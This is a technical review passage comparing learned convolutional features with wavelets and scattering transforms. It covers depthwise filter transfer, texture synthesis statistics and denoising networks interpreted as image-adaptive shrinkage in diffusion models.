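In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025) proposed that depthwise filters converge to general sets that do not depend on the data, the task or the architecture. To test this, they split ImageNet into man-made and natural objects and trained a ConvNeXt Tiny on the man-made half. They then copied its depthwise filters into a new network, froze them and trained the other weights on the natural half. The new network reached 86.9% accuracy, the same as a network that learned its own filters. Shuffling the copied filters across layers lowered accuracy only to 86.2%. Repeating only the filters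 from the first three layers throughout the network again gave 86.9%.

Deep layers in this network therefore do not need their own spatial filters. Yosinski and colleagues (2014) had found that freezing transferred layers beyond the third lowered accuracy, which suggested the opposite. But they transferred ordinary convolutions, which include channel mixing as well as spatial filters.

Transfers between collections of different sizes were less even. A small ConvNeXt with frozen filters from a network trained on 75,000 food photographs classified pets with 61.9% accuracy, compared with 52.4% when the filters came from a network trained on the 4,000 pet photographs. Using the pet filters to classify food lowered accuracy from 87.3% to 78.2%. More training images generally gave better filters, whatever the images showed. This fits the idea that filters converge to a common set, though filters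 trained on small collections evidently don't fully converge.

The same group reduced the set to eight filters in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* (Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues, 2025). Most trained depthwise filters were approximately $af+b$, where $f$ is one of the eight and $a$ and $b$ are numbers. Networks with these eight filters frozen exceeded 80% accuracy on ImageNet.

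### Are Gaussian derivatives wavelets?

Lindeberg and colleagues modelled the eight filters, which come from ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, with discrete versions of a Gaussian and its derivatives. One filter is a Gaussian blob. Another sharpens the image by subtracting a Laplacian, the sum of the horizontal and vertical second derivatives. Two are centred first derivatives, and the other four are finer first derivatives about half a pixel off centre.

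The width of each model filter was chosen in several ways, including minimising the pixel-by-pixel difference from the learned filter and matching how far the learned filter's weights spread around the centre. Matching the spread, measured on the pixel grid, gave the most accurate networks, even though minimising the difference by definition gave a closer pixel-by-pixel match. Letting training adjust the widths improved accuracy only marginally.

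A horizontal first derivative of a Gaussian is proportional to

$$-x\,e^{-(x^2+y^2)/(2s^2)}.$$

A first-derivative-of-Gaussian filter is a wavelet because it has one positive and one negative lobe, weights that sum to zero, one scale and one orientation. It is also close to the wavelets used in scattering transforms. In a cross-section perpendicular to the stripes, the imaginary part of Bruna and Mallat's Morlet wavelet has a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with the best-fitting Gaussian derivative.

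The whole set of eight also differs from a scattering filter bank in that it has two directions, where a scattering transform usually has eight, and covers only fine scales, so larger patterns depend on subsampling and on stacking layers. An edge filter at any angle $\theta$ is $\cos\theta$ times the horizontal derivative plus $\sin\theta$ times the vertical one, so the missing directions are easy to recover. Along a row, the off-centre filters (−1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 1) add up to the centred first derivative (−1, 0, 1), and subtracting the first from the second gives the second derivative (1, −2, 1). Channel mixing can form these combinations when several channels carry the same map.

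Describing filters as $af+b$ also ignores whether their weights sum to zero, as a wavelet's must. Adding $b$ to every weight adds $b$ times the local sum of the input to the output, so a filter that gave zero on uniform areas no longer does. Lindeberg and colleagues argue that bias terms can compensate for this, but a bias is the same at every position and the local sum is not. A good fit up to a constant therefore does not establish that the trained filter's weights sum to zero.

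### What random filters show

Gavrikov and Keuper froze every spatial filter at its random starting value and trained only the other weights, including the 1×1 convolutions. On ImageNet, ResNet-50, MobileNet and several similar networks lost between 3.2 and 8.2 points of accuracy, but ResNet-18 lost 35.3 points.

The networks that did well apply a 1×1 convolution after each spatial one. Without a nonlinearity between them, the two steps amount to a single convolution whose filters are learned combinations of the random ones:

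$$\sum_j a_j\,(w_j\star x)=\Big(\sum_j a_j w_j\Big)\star x.$$

ResNet-18 has no 1×1 convolutions directly after its 3×3 filters to mix their outputs. When Gavrikov and Keuper added one after each spatial convolution in a variant of the network, accuracy with frozen random filters rose from 37.9% to 61.3%. Accuracy reached 71.3% with 8 times as many random filters and 72.5% with 64 times as many. The original network with trained filters reached 72.6%.

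The last two results are weak evidence about whether random filter shapes are good enough. With enough independent filters, a network can reproduce any 3×3 layer by adjusting only the mixing weights, even if the filters are random and frozen. For a layer with 64 input and 64 output channels, this takes nine times the original number of filters. ResNet-50 is a better test, because normalisation and a ReLU separate its 3×3 filters from the next 1×1 convolution, so it can't combine random filters to reproduce other filters exactly. Its moderate drop in accuracy suggests that most of its accuracy doesn't depend on the shapes of its 3×3 filters.

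Random filters fall further behind trained ones as they get larger. A trained 9×9 filter varies mostly near its centre, while ordinary random weights vary equally everywhere, and combining them doesn't change that. Gavrikov and Keuper found that the accuracy gap grew with filter size unless they added many more combinations. The ConvNeXt-Tiny results are consistent with this. With 7×7 filters, ordinary random weights lowered accuracy by 12 points, but random weights that were smooth and concentrated near the centre lowered it by less than one. Large filters therefore benefit from smoothness and concentration near the centre, which wavelets share with many other filters, and their exact shapes matter much less.

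### What second-order scattering responds to

Simple spatial filters can still produce complicated features after several layers, and a trained network and a scattering transform differ more in these features than in their filters. Cotter and Kingsbury compared the image patterns that excite each, using a two-order transform with four scales and six orientations. For each scattering channel, they found the nine ImageNet validation images that produced the strongest responses. To draw the part of each image that caused the response, they ran the transform backwards from that response alone, restoring the phases saved during the forward pass.

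First-order scattering channels responded to edges, much like AlexNet's first layer. Second-order channels with the same orientation at both steps also responded mostly to edges, some with ripples along them. When the two orientations were far apart, such as 15° and 105°, the pictures showed checkerboards. A similar method applied to VGG's conv2_2 layer showed corners, crosses and curves as well as edges.

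Cotter and Kingsbury suggest that this difference may explain why scattering classified about 83% of CIFAR-10 correctly while trained networks reached 93%. But the comparison is only visual and covers a sample of channels. VGG also has an advantage in depth, because conv2_2 is its fourth convolution. The pictures show what excites each channel most, which doesn't establish how much a classifier can extract from all the channels together.

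Cotter and Kingsbury made a scattering transform respond to corner-like shapes by combining orientations before taking the modulus. At each position, they multiplied the complex responses of four neighbouring orientations by 1, $i$, $i$ and 1, added them and took the modulus of the sum. Combining responses from a 3×3 neighbourhood as well gave more complicated shapes, including a ring. Each resulting channel responds equally to two versions of its shape that are almost orthogonal as images, an advantage it shares with complex wavelets. They chose the combinations by hand and did not report classification results for them.

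### Curve detectors

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) describes a well-known example of a learned shape feature in InceptionV1, an image network that Google researchers introduced in 2014. Individual channels respond to curves facing a particular way, such as the bottom of a bowl, but not to the same curves turned upside down.

A fixed scattering cascade can't make this distinction within one averaging window. Turning an image $x$ by 180° about the centre of the window gives $x'(u)=x(-u)$. A Morlet wavelet turned by 180° becomes its own complex conjugate, and the image is real, so

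$$|x'\star\psi|(u)=|x\star\psi|(-u).$$

The first modulus map is also rotated by a half-turn, and the same argument applies to every later modulus map. The final average over a symmetric window is the same for a map and its rotated copy. A bowl ∪ and an arch ∩ that are half-turns of each other therefore have identical coefficients, however many orders the transform computes. A classifier can still tell them apart if they extend over several windows, but it has to learn the difference.

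One of the eight depthwise filters, followed by channel mixing and a ReLU, can separate the bowl from the arch. Suppose channel A marks lines that slope down to the right, and channel B marks lines that slope up to the right. The bowl has its A line on the left and its B line on the right, and the arch has them the other way round. A horizontal derivative filter, which measures right minus left, gives −1 on A and +1 on B for the bowl, and +1 on A and −1 on B for the arch. If the mixing step subtracts the A output from the B output, the results are 2 for the bowl and −2 for the arch, and a ReLU keeps only the bowl. A scattering transform takes the modulus before any mixing, which turns all four outputs into 1, so the two shapes give the same result.

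## Can wavelet statistics reproduce the textures that learned features capture?

Gravel or tree bark looks the same however its details are arranged, so averages over the image might describe it fully. In *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015), Gatys, Ecker and Bethge generated convincing textures by matching 176,640 statistics of a trained network, and concluded that its learned filters were crucial. In *Generalized Rectifier Wavelet Covariance Models For Texture Synthesis* (2022), Brochard, Zhang and Mallat report similar visual quality on greyscale textures with about 39,000 statistics of fixed wavelets. Random filters can also produce convincing textures, so a realistic texture is weak evidence that a network has learned special features.

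### Synthesis as a test of features

Let $C(x)$ be a list of statistics of an image $x$, such as the average strength of its vertical edges. To test the list, researchers compute it for a sample texture $\bar x$, start from random noise and adjust the pixels by gradient descent to solve

$$\min_x \|C(x)-C(\bar x)\|^2 .$$

If a texture synthesized from the statistics looks like the sample, the statistics captured what matters visually. They are incomplete if the texture has the right grain but lacks the sample's pebbles. The idea goes back to Béla Julesz, who conjectured in 1962 that textures with the same local statistics look alike.

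Usually only one image of a material is available, so the method assumes that averages over that image are close to averages over all images of the material. This assumption, called ergodicity, is more plausible for small structures than for large ones. An image of 256 by 256 pixels has room for about 256 structures that are 16 pixels across. If they are roughly independent, the error of an average is about 1/16 of the variation among them. Only four structures of 128 pixels fit, so the error is about half the variation. Zhang and colleagues rely on the same assumption for a texture classifier.

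Synthesized images can look right even when the statistics are a poor model of the texture. If the statistics included every pixel value, synthesis would copy the sample, so the outputs must also differ from the sample and from one another. Synthesis can also fail when the statistics are adequate, because gradient descent may stop early or tend to reach unusual images among those that match. In *Multiscale Sparse Microcanonical Models*, Bruna and Mallat (2018) tested a random Gaussian texture that a single statistic defines completely. Gradient descent on that statistic produced images with the wrong power spectrum, while matching 40 wavelet energies came much closer to the right one.

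### From 710 statistics to 177,000

In the standard wavelet model, which dates from 2000, Javier Portilla and Eero Simoncelli filtered a greyscale texture with wavelets at four scales and in four directions and computed 710 statistics. By Brochard and colleagues' formulas, 472 of these describe the moduli of the wavelet responses and how they vary together across neighbouring positions, directions and scales. Another 125 are correlations between raw responses at nearby positions, 96 compare phases at neighbouring scales, and the remaining 17 describe distributions of pixel values and filter outputs. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026), which still uses the model to generate test images, notes that it works particularly well on regular and homogeneous textures. It does worse on complicated shapes, such as a pile of radishes.

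Gatys and colleagues replaced the wavelets with VGG-19, a 19-layer network trained to recognise objects, and used only one kind of statistic. If $F_{ik}$ is the value of channel $i$ at position $k$, they compute

$$G_{ij}=\sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}$$

for every pair of channels in a layer. This number, an entry of the layer's Gram matrix, is large when both channels respond strongly at the same positions. The sum discards the positions themselves.

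Matching only the first layer produced little more than noise with the right spectrum. Adding deeper layers reproduced larger and larger structures, until the synthesised versions of some natural textures were almost indistinguishable from the originals. Using every layer up to the fourth pooling step required about 852,000 statistics, but using one layer per scale required only 176,640 and worked nearly as well. Keeping 64 principal components per layer reduced the number to about 10,000 with little loss of quality. Even the 1,024 channel averages produced recognisable texture. Bruna and Mallat object that the usual versions have more statistics than the image has pixels, so the estimates are not guaranteed to converge as they should for an ergodic texture.

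The Gram matrices also retain information about objects. A linear classifier on the matrix from VGG's last pooling layer had the correct ImageNet category in its top five predictions for 87.7% of images, compared with 88.6% for the whole network. The category information in the network therefore depends little on where its late features occur.

### Do the filters need training?

When Gatys and colleagues gave VGG random weights, synthesis failed. A year later, *Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters* (Ustyuzhaninov, Brendel and colleagues, 2016), which Gatys and Bethge co-wrote, showed that random filters can synthesize textures. It uses a single untrained convolutional layer with a ReLU. The best version has 1,024 random filters, from 3×3 to 55×55 pixels, and matches the Gram matrix of the outputs.

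Judged by eye, the random-filter network's textures often rivalled VGG's and sometimes surpassed them, especially for brick walls and grids. Random filters also did at least as well as filters of the same size learned from patches of photographs. On grids, the random-filter images had a lower VGG loss (a smaller mismatch in VGG's statistics) than the images made by minimising that loss. The optimisation through VGG had evidently failed to reach the lowest loss possible, so some of VGG's failures on regular patterns may come from the optimiser rather than from its features.

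Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues suspect that the earlier experiment with random weights failed because the optimisation stopped too soon. The networks also differed, since the earlier one had many layers of 3×3 filters and theirs had a single layer with filters of several sizes. *Sound texture synthesis using convolutional neural networks* (2019) likewise found that untrained networks worked as well as trained ones for sounds.

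Textures synthesised with the random filters vary less than those synthesised with VGG. The filters' 1,024 channels form 524,800 distinct pairs, while a 256×256 colour image has only 196,608 values. In unpublished trials with deeper random networks, the synthesis sometimes reproduced the original image exactly.

These results show that VGG's features are sufficient for textures, but they don't show that training made them sufficient. Texture synthesis is also a less demanding test of learning than classification. On ImageNet, a linear classifier on fixed scattering features puts the right category in its top five only about half as often as the one on VGG's Gram matrix.

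### Scattering averages

Bruna and Mallat used far fewer statistics. They averaged the image and its first- and second-order scattering coefficients over all positions. With $J$ scales and $Q$ directions, this gives at most $1+JQ+J^2Q^2$ statistics. One test at four scales used 422, compared with 38 for first-order averages alone.

Matching only the energy of each wavelet's output reproduced the nearly Gaussian textures in a standard collection of photographs but destroyed the geometry of the others. First-order scattering averages gave images with smoother regions and sharper boundaries. Adding second-order averages brought the geometry much closer to that of the originals. Bruna and Mallat judged these results by eye because nobody knows the random process behind a photographed texture.

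The process that generates a simulated texture is known, so the error in synthetic versions can be measured. The Ising model, a simple model of a magnet, is a grid of values +1 and −1 in which neighbours tend to agree. Bruna and Mallat compared the energy of synthetic grids with the true average energy near the temperature at which large patches form. The relative squared error was 0.009 for scattering, 0.05 for first-order averages and 0.07 for wavelet energies.

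Another test used small spots at random positions, packed more densely along horizontal bands. First-order averages reproduced isolated spots but not the bands. Second-order coefficients reproduced both, because the first wavelet responds to the spots and the second to their spacing.

### What the modulus removes

Scattering averages cannot distinguish a texture from its photographic negative if the two have the same mean brightness. Taking the negative changes the sign of every wavelet response, and the modulus removes the sign. White pebbles on dark soil can therefore have the same statistics as dark pebbles on white sand.

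Two striped patterns show what is missing:

$$x_{\pm}(u)=\cos u\pm\tfrac12\cos 2u .$$

The pattern with the plus sign has narrow bright lines on a dark ground, and the other has narrow dark lines on a bright ground. Suppose one wavelet isolates each wave. The responses are

$$z=\tfrac12e^{iu},\qquad z'=\pm\tfrac14e^{2iu},$$

and their moduli are ½ and ¼ in both patterns. What distinguishes the patterns is how the fine wave lines up with the coarse one.

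An ordinary correlation between the two responses does not detect this alignment, because their phases turn at different speeds and the product $z'\bar z=\pm\tfrac18e^{iu}$ averages to zero over a period. Doubling the phase of $z$ while keeping its modulus gives $\tfrac12e^{2iu}$, which turns at the same speed as $z'$. The average of its product with $\bar z'$ is $+\tfrac18$ for the bright lines and $-\tfrac18$ for the dark ones. Shifting the image turns both factors by the same angle, so this average does not depend on the texture's position.

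The 96 phase statistics of the Portilla–Simoncelli model work this way. Unlike scattering coefficients averaged over the whole image, they can also distinguish a pattern from the same pattern rotated by 180°, such as roof tiles that overlap downward from tiles that overlap upward.

A ReLU makes the phase-doubled component without a separate step. Cutting off the negative half of a wave gives

$$\max(0,\cos u)=\frac1\pi+\frac12\cos u+\frac{2}{3\pi}\cos 2u-\dots,$$

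which contains a constant, the original wave and a wave at twice the frequency. In the example, multiplying the rectified real parts of $z$ and $z'$ and averaging gives about 0.019 for the bright lines and 0.005 for the dark ones. The correlations between ReLU channels in VGG can pick up such alignments too.

### Rectified wavelets against VGG

Brochard and colleagues built their model on this property. They apply a ReLU to the real and imaginary parts of each wavelet response and to the negatives of both. The sum of these four outputs approximates a modulus. They compute covariances between the rectified responses, rather than this sum, at different scales, in different directions and at positions up to 16 pixels apart. With five scales, four directions and 41 displacements, their formula gives about 39,000 statistics.

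A smaller version, with about 3,900 statistics, compares only neighbouring scales and uses displacements only within a single wavelet's output. It reproduced shapes and contours less well than the main version. A version four times as large as the main one tended to copy patches of the sample, which reduced the variety of the results.

Brochard and colleagues compared their model with an extended Portilla–Simoncelli model, which had more scales, directions and displacements than the original and about 3,200 statistics in total. They found their own model clearly better than the extended one and similar to VGG and the random filters. For colour textures, about 113,000 wavelet statistics were enough for similar quality.

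They also measured the VGG loss of synthetic greyscale textures. The table gives it in units of $10^{-5}$, and lower is better.

| Texture | Portilla–Simoncelli | Rectified wavelets | VGG | Random filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radishes | 23.7 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Cherries | 66.8 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Gravel | 72.5 | 6.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Turbulence | 24.2 | 5.6 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

The rectified wavelets reduce the older model's loss by a factor of 4 to 14. Their remaining gap to VGG is hard to interpret because the loss is biased towards VGG, whose images are made by minimising it. The loss is also unstable at low values. A final adjustment of the brightness distribution raised the loss of one VGG image from about 0.002 to 5.4 in these units without visibly changing the image. Random-filter images sometimes scored best even when they looked little like the sample.

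### Contours, regular layouts and objects

Long contours are difficult to reproduce because local statistics have to constrain distant parts of the same line. The displacements in the rectified-wavelet model help with this. On a picture of aligned tiles, VGG produced plausible tiles but lost the alignment, which the wavelet model preserved. Berger and Memisevic had already addressed this weakness in 2017 by adding displacements to the correlations between VGG's channels. The difference on tiles therefore comes partly from the choice of statistics rather than the filters.

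Larger wavelets could also capture larger structures, but one image contains few examples of those structures. The wavelet model failed to reproduce large bubbles with four scales and reproduced the sample almost exactly with six. Five scales gave the best balance on images 256 pixels wide.

Brochard and colleagues found that all the models they compared failed on a picture of flowers, in which petals have to form whole objects. They suggest adding a second layer of wavelets, as in a scattering transform. *Texture synthesis via projection onto multiscale, multilayer statistics* (2021) had already proposed statistics from several layers of real-valued wavelets. A deeper network alone does not solve the problem. When Gatys and colleagues applied their method to an ordinary photograph, the result kept local pieces of the scene but scrambled their arrangement.

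Physicists use these statistics differently, because they need synthetic fields with the right physics as well as the right look. *Multiscale Turbulence Synthesis* (2025) used scattering coefficients to check artificial two-dimensional turbulence made by another method. Standard measures barely detected differences that were visible to the eye. The scattering coefficients showed that the relation between directions was initially right, but that the relation between scales weakened at the wrong rate as the scales moved apart. Others have matched scattering statistics directly, and *SCRAPL* (2026) cites applications to computer music and the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation from the early universe.

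### Learning a small set of statistics

VGG learned its features for recognising objects, so it is a poor guide to how well features trained on textures could work. Zhao and Simoncelli (2026), in *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion*, trained a network to remove noise from textures, using a million homogeneous patches of photographs. The network computes 512 statistics from each patch of 128×128 pixels, or 49,152 colour values. It is therefore far less able to copy a patch than VGG, which uses 176,640 statistics.

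Zhao and Simoncelli used DreamSim, a computed score of visual similarity, to compare the two models on 5,640 test images. They generated ten samples per image with each model and counted a tie when the difference was not statistically significant.

| Test images | 512 learned statistics better | VGG better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 599 more homogeneous | 411 | 118 | 70 |
| 5,041 less homogeneous | 1,987 | 1,994 | 1,060 |

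The learned statistics have a clear advantage on images that resemble their training data and no advantage on other images. DreamSim compares one pair of images at a time, so it does not measure variety, and it is not a test with human observers.

Images synthesized from an equal mix of two textures' VGG statistics contained patches of one texture beside patches of the other. When the learned statistics or those of the Portilla–Simoncelli model were mixed in the same way, the result was a uniform texture with intermediate features.

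Zhao and Simoncelli found that their model produced much better samples than the Portilla–Simoncelli model. Their results show that training can make a texture description far more compact than VGG's, but they did not test the rectified wavelets, so their results don't show how much training improves on the best wavelet model. Their model's 512 statistics are also harder to interpret, since each comes from a deep network, while a wavelet statistic has known scales, directions and phases.

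## Do networks trained to remove noise go beyond wavelets?

Wavelet denoising shrinks an image's coefficients in a fixed basis. *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks* (Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues, 2019) showed that a trained network can be interpreted as doing the same in a basis that changes with the image. *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues, 2023) showed that the vectors of this basis oscillate along contours and across smooth regions. This makes convolutional networks nearly optimal on some images with curved edges, which wavelets handle badly, but suboptimal on some simpler images.

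### Wavelet shrinkage

A denoiser receives an image $y=x+z$, where $z$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel, and estimates the clean image $x$. *Solving Imaging Inverse Problems Using Plug-and-Play Denoisers* (2025) recounts that the oldest methods average neighbouring pixels, which also blurs edges. In the 1990s researchers began to compute the image's wavelet coefficients, shrink the small ones and invert the transform. They often used an orthonormal basis, which represents the image without loss using as many coefficients as there are pixels.

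For example, a row of four pixels might have the clean values 10, 10, 2, 2 and the noisy values 11, 9, 2, 3. The row's coefficients in the Haar basis are half the sum of all four pixels, half the difference between the sums of the left and right pairs, and the difference within each pair divided by $\sqrt2$.

| | Sum | Left − right | Within left pair | Within right pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 12 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
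| Noisy | 12.5 | 7.5 | 1.4 | −0.7 |
| After removing values below 2 | 12.5 | 7.5 | 0 | 0 |

Transforming back gives 10, 10, 2.5, 2.5. The squared error has dropped from 3 to 0.5, and the edge is still sharp. Soft-thresholding would also pull the two large coefficients towards zero.

In general, shrinkage multiplies the $k$-th coefficient by a factor $\lambda_k$ between 0 and 1. If we knew the clean coefficient $c_k$, the best factor would be

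$$\lambda_k=\frac{c_k^2}{c_k^2+\sigma^2},$$

which is close to 1 for strong coefficients and close to 0 for weak ones. The expected squared error is then $\sum_k\min(c_k^2,\sigma^2)$, up to a factor of 2. For the row above with $\sigma=1$, this sum is 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2, compared with 4 for the untreated noise. If the same energy were spread evenly over the four coefficients, each would be about 7.2 and the sum would be 4, so shrinkage would gain almost nothing. Soft-thresholding comes within a logarithmic factor of this ideal error without knowing the clean image.

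### Why curved edges are expensive

Wavelet shrinkage is close to the best possible way to remove noise from a row of pixels that is smooth apart from a few jumps, because only a few wavelets at each scale overlap a jump and the rest have tiny coefficients. The same holds for images whose only irregularities are isolated points.

An edge in an image is a curve, and small wavelets have to cover its whole length. Suppose the image has unlimited resolution and the wavelets have norm 1. A wavelet of width $w$ that straddles the edge has a coefficient of roughly $w$, and covering the edge takes roughly $1/w$ such wavelets. The coefficients above the noise level are those with $w>\sigma$. There are about $1/\sigma$ of them, and each contributes an error of $\sigma^2$, which adds up to about $\sigma$. The coefficients below the noise level add about the same amount, so the total error is proportional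 to $\sigma$.

This rate doesn't improve if the edge is very smooth, because each wavelet responds to its own short piece of the edge. A basis whose vectors run along the edge could describe a smooth one with far fewer coefficients.

### Reading a trained denoiser as shrinkage

For a given input, each ReLU in a network multiplies its value by 1 or by 0. If the network has no biases, everything else it does is also multiplication by fixed weights, and the whole computation collapses into one matrix:

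$$f(y)=A_y\,y.$$

$A_y$ is the Jacobian of the network at $y$, the matrix describing how each output pixel responds to a small change in each input pixel. It depends on $y$ because different images activate different ReLUs.

Mohan and colleagues removed the biases because ordinary denoisers failed at noise levels outside their training range, where the biases added a large spurious image to the output. The bias-free versions, trained only on noise up to $\sigma=10$ on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, worked well at $\sigma=90$.

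Each row of $A_y$ contains the weights the network uses to average noisy pixels into an estimate of one clean pixel. In uniform regions these weights spread out evenly, and near an edge they stay on one side of it. With more noise, they cover a larger area.

The matrix also turned out to be nearly symmetric, so its eigenvectors $e_k$ form an approximately orthonormal basis, and

$$f(y)\approx\sum_k\lambda_k\,\langle y,e_k\rangle\,e_k .$$

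This is the formula for shrinkage, with the eigenvalues as shrinkage factors. For example, a denoiser that replaces two pixels by their average has the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}.$$

Up to scaling, its eigenvectors are (1, 1), with eigenvalue 1, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 0, so it keeps the average and discards the difference.

In patches of 40×40 pixels, most of the 1,600 eigenvalues were close to zero. The eigenvectors with larger eigenvalues showed features of the clean image and contained nearly all of its energy. As the noise level $\sigma$ rose, their effective number fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sigma$. Each of these eigenvectors lets through noise with variance $\sigma^2$, so the total error was roughly proportional to $\sigma$.

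That is the same rate as for wavelets on an edge, so the rate on photographs is not evidence that the networks have an advantage over wavelets. Their lower error is evidence of an advantage, but it doesn't explain where the advantage comes from. Mohan and colleagues also stress that their analysis is local, because a small change in the image switches some ReLUs on or off and changes the matrix.

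*A signal processing interpretation of noise-reduction convolutional neural networks* (Zavala-Mondragón, de With and van der Sommen, 2023) compares the encoder of a denoising network to a wavelet transform, its nonlinearities to thresholding, and its decoder to the inverse transform. In this scheme, a bias can set the threshold. Bias-free networks have no fixed thresholds, so any threshold they apply must be computed from the image and must double when the image's contrast doubles.

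### Two training sets, one function

Diffusion models also use denoisers to generate images, starting from pure noise and removing a little of it at a time. If the denoiser has only memorised its training images, the model will reproduce them.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues split a collection of 80×80-pixel face photographs into separate sets and trained a network on each. Each network was a U-Net with 7.6 million weights. A U-Net shrinks the image through several convolutional blocks and then enlarges it again. The researchers then started two of the networks from the same noise image and compared the faces they generated.

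With 1 to 100 training images, each network reproduced faces from its own set. With 1,000, it generated distorted versions of them. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces that resembled nothing in either training set, and the denoising error was the same on training and test images. Results were similar for pictures of bedrooms, where 20,000 images were enough at 32×32 pixels. The convergence isn't perfect, since the two face networks trained with 100,000 images each generated different faces from one starting noise image.

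Agreement between the networks doesn't show that they are accurate, because two networks of the same design could have the same errors. Nobody knows the optimal denoiser for photographs of faces, so the networks can't be checked against it.

### Bases that follow the image

The best possible denoiser outputs the average of all clean images that could have produced $y$, weighted by their probability given $y$. Its Jacobian is the covariance of those images divided by $\sigma^2$, so the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues are the directions in which the clean image is most uncertain. For example, if the noise hides the exact position of a jawline, one such direction shifts the jawline slightly.

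In the face denoisers, the leading eigenvectors were waves that followed the contours of the face or filled its smooth regions, and they became finer as the eigenvalues decreased. The researchers call this a geometry-adaptive harmonic basis. To find out whether it comes from the faces or from the network, they trained on synthetic images for which the optimal denoiser is known mathematically, at least approximately.

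| Training images | What an optimal denoiser does | What the network did |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth regions with smooth contours | Uses waves along contours and in regions | Nearly reached the optimal rate |
| Disks of varying position, size and brightness | Keeps 5 directions | Kept those 5 and extra waves |
| One face at varying contrast | Keeps 1 direction | Kept that one and extra waves |
| Sine waves of one frequency | Keeps 2 directions | Kept extra waves |
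| Faces with all pixels shuffled in the same way | Does as well as on ordinary faces | Did much worse |

For the images in the first row, the theoretically optimal error is proportional to $\sigma^{2\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$, where $\alpha$ measures how smooth the regions and contours are. Bandlets, which are bases that bend along contours, achieve this rate. With $\alpha=4$ the error is proportional to $\sigma^{1.6}$, so a tenfold reduction in noise lowers the error by a factor of about 40, compared with 10 for wavelets. The trained networks closely matched the optimal rates.

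This result shows most clearly what the networks add to fixed wavelets. Wavelet shrinkage adapts to the image only by choosing which coefficients to keep, whereas the network changes the patterns that make up the basis. But it has to find that basis from the noisy image. If any basis were allowed, the first basis vector could be the noisy image itself, and no noise would be removed. Bandlet methods avoid this by choosing from a limited dictionary. The networks have no explicit dictionary, but their bias toward waves that follow contours limits them in a similar way.

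In the other rows, that preference makes denoising worse. A disk image has five adjustable quantities: two coordinates, a radius and two brightness levels. An optimal denoiser lets through noise only along the five corresponding directions, with a total error of $5\sigma^2$ when the noise is weak. The network also let through some noise along waves on the disk's edge and in the background, and the number of these waves grew as the noise fell. Training on 100,000 disks didn't remove the waves, so they probably come from the architecture and the training procedure. The researchers suspect that convolutions produce the waves and ReLUs make them adapt to the image, but don't precisely define the class of bases.

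### A rival account built from patches

The eigenvectors describe how a denoiser behaves around one image, but they don't predict which image a diffusion model will generate. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) derived a denoiser that predicts this without using wavelets or any other basis.

The denoiser that is optimal for a finite training set averages the training images, giving an image at distance $d$ from the noisy input $y$ a weight proportional to $e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the noise level. With $\sigma=1$ and squared distances of 10 and 30, the nearer image has about 22,000 times the weight of the other. As the noise decreases, the nearest training image gets nearly all the weight, so a diffusion model with this denoiser can only reproduce its training set.

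A convolutional network can't carry out this computation if each output pixel depends only on a limited neighbourhood and the same rule applies everywhere. Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best denoiser under these two restrictions. Leaving out a rescaling of the image, it is

$$\hat x(u)=\frac{\sum_p w_p\,p(0)}{\sum_p w_p},\qquad w_p=e^{-\|y_u-p\|^2/2\sigma^2},$$

where $y_u$ is the noisy patch around the pixel $u$, $p$ runs over all patches of that size in the training set, and $p(0)$ is the centre pixel of $p$. Distant parts of the image can now settle on patches from different training images, and the result is a mosaic. If the training set contains only one black and one white image and the patches are 3×3, the model generates many black-and-white patterns, in all of which every pixel has the majority colour of its own 3×3 neighbourhood.

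Given the same starting noise, the formula closely predicted the outputs of trained convolutional networks. Its median $r^2$, the share of pixel variation it accounted for, was between 0.89 and 0.96 on four collections of small images. The best-fitting version of the formula varied, and for a network trained on faces it was one that compares patches only at the same location. The formula also reproduced trousers with three legs. Late in the process the patches are less than about 5 pixels wide, so the number of legs formed elsewhere in the picture can't affect what forms in a given part.

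Kamb and Ganguli calibrated the patch size to the trained networks at each noise level, so it is not a prediction. For a network with attention layers, which combine distant positions, the median $r^2$ was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the denoiser that memorises.

The patch model resembles non-local means, a classical alternative to wavelets that estimates each pixel by averaging pixels with similar surroundings. The patch model does not necessarily contradict the harmonic bases, since its formula also has a Jacobian. It may also be compatible with the convergence of networks trained on separate faces, because two large collections contain nearly the same small patches, though this argument is weaker for the large patches in the early steps.

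### Does the preference come from the network or the images?

*Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026) presents a common framework for such analytic models. It covers a competing model by Lukoianov and colleagues (2025), who attribute the locality of diffusion models to the statistics of the training images rather than to convolution.

Shuffling the face images moves related pixels far apart but preserves all the information about which pixels vary together. If only these statistics mattered, the network would have done as well as before, but it did much worse. Yet after the researchers put the pixels back in order, the eigenvectors still followed the face, though less precisely. In that network, both the architecture and the data seem to have shaped the basis.

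Transformers give another reason to doubt that harmonic bases are a general feature of good denoisers. *On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization of Diffusion Transformers* (2024) did not find them in transformer-based diffusion models. Generalisation was instead associated with local attention, and restricting some layers to local windows improved generalisation when training data were scarce. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) similarly reports that U-Nets favour harmonic patterns, while transformers do not appear to. Locality thus has support in both architectures, while the evidence for harmonic bases comes from convolutional networks.

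### How local filters could produce waves along a contour

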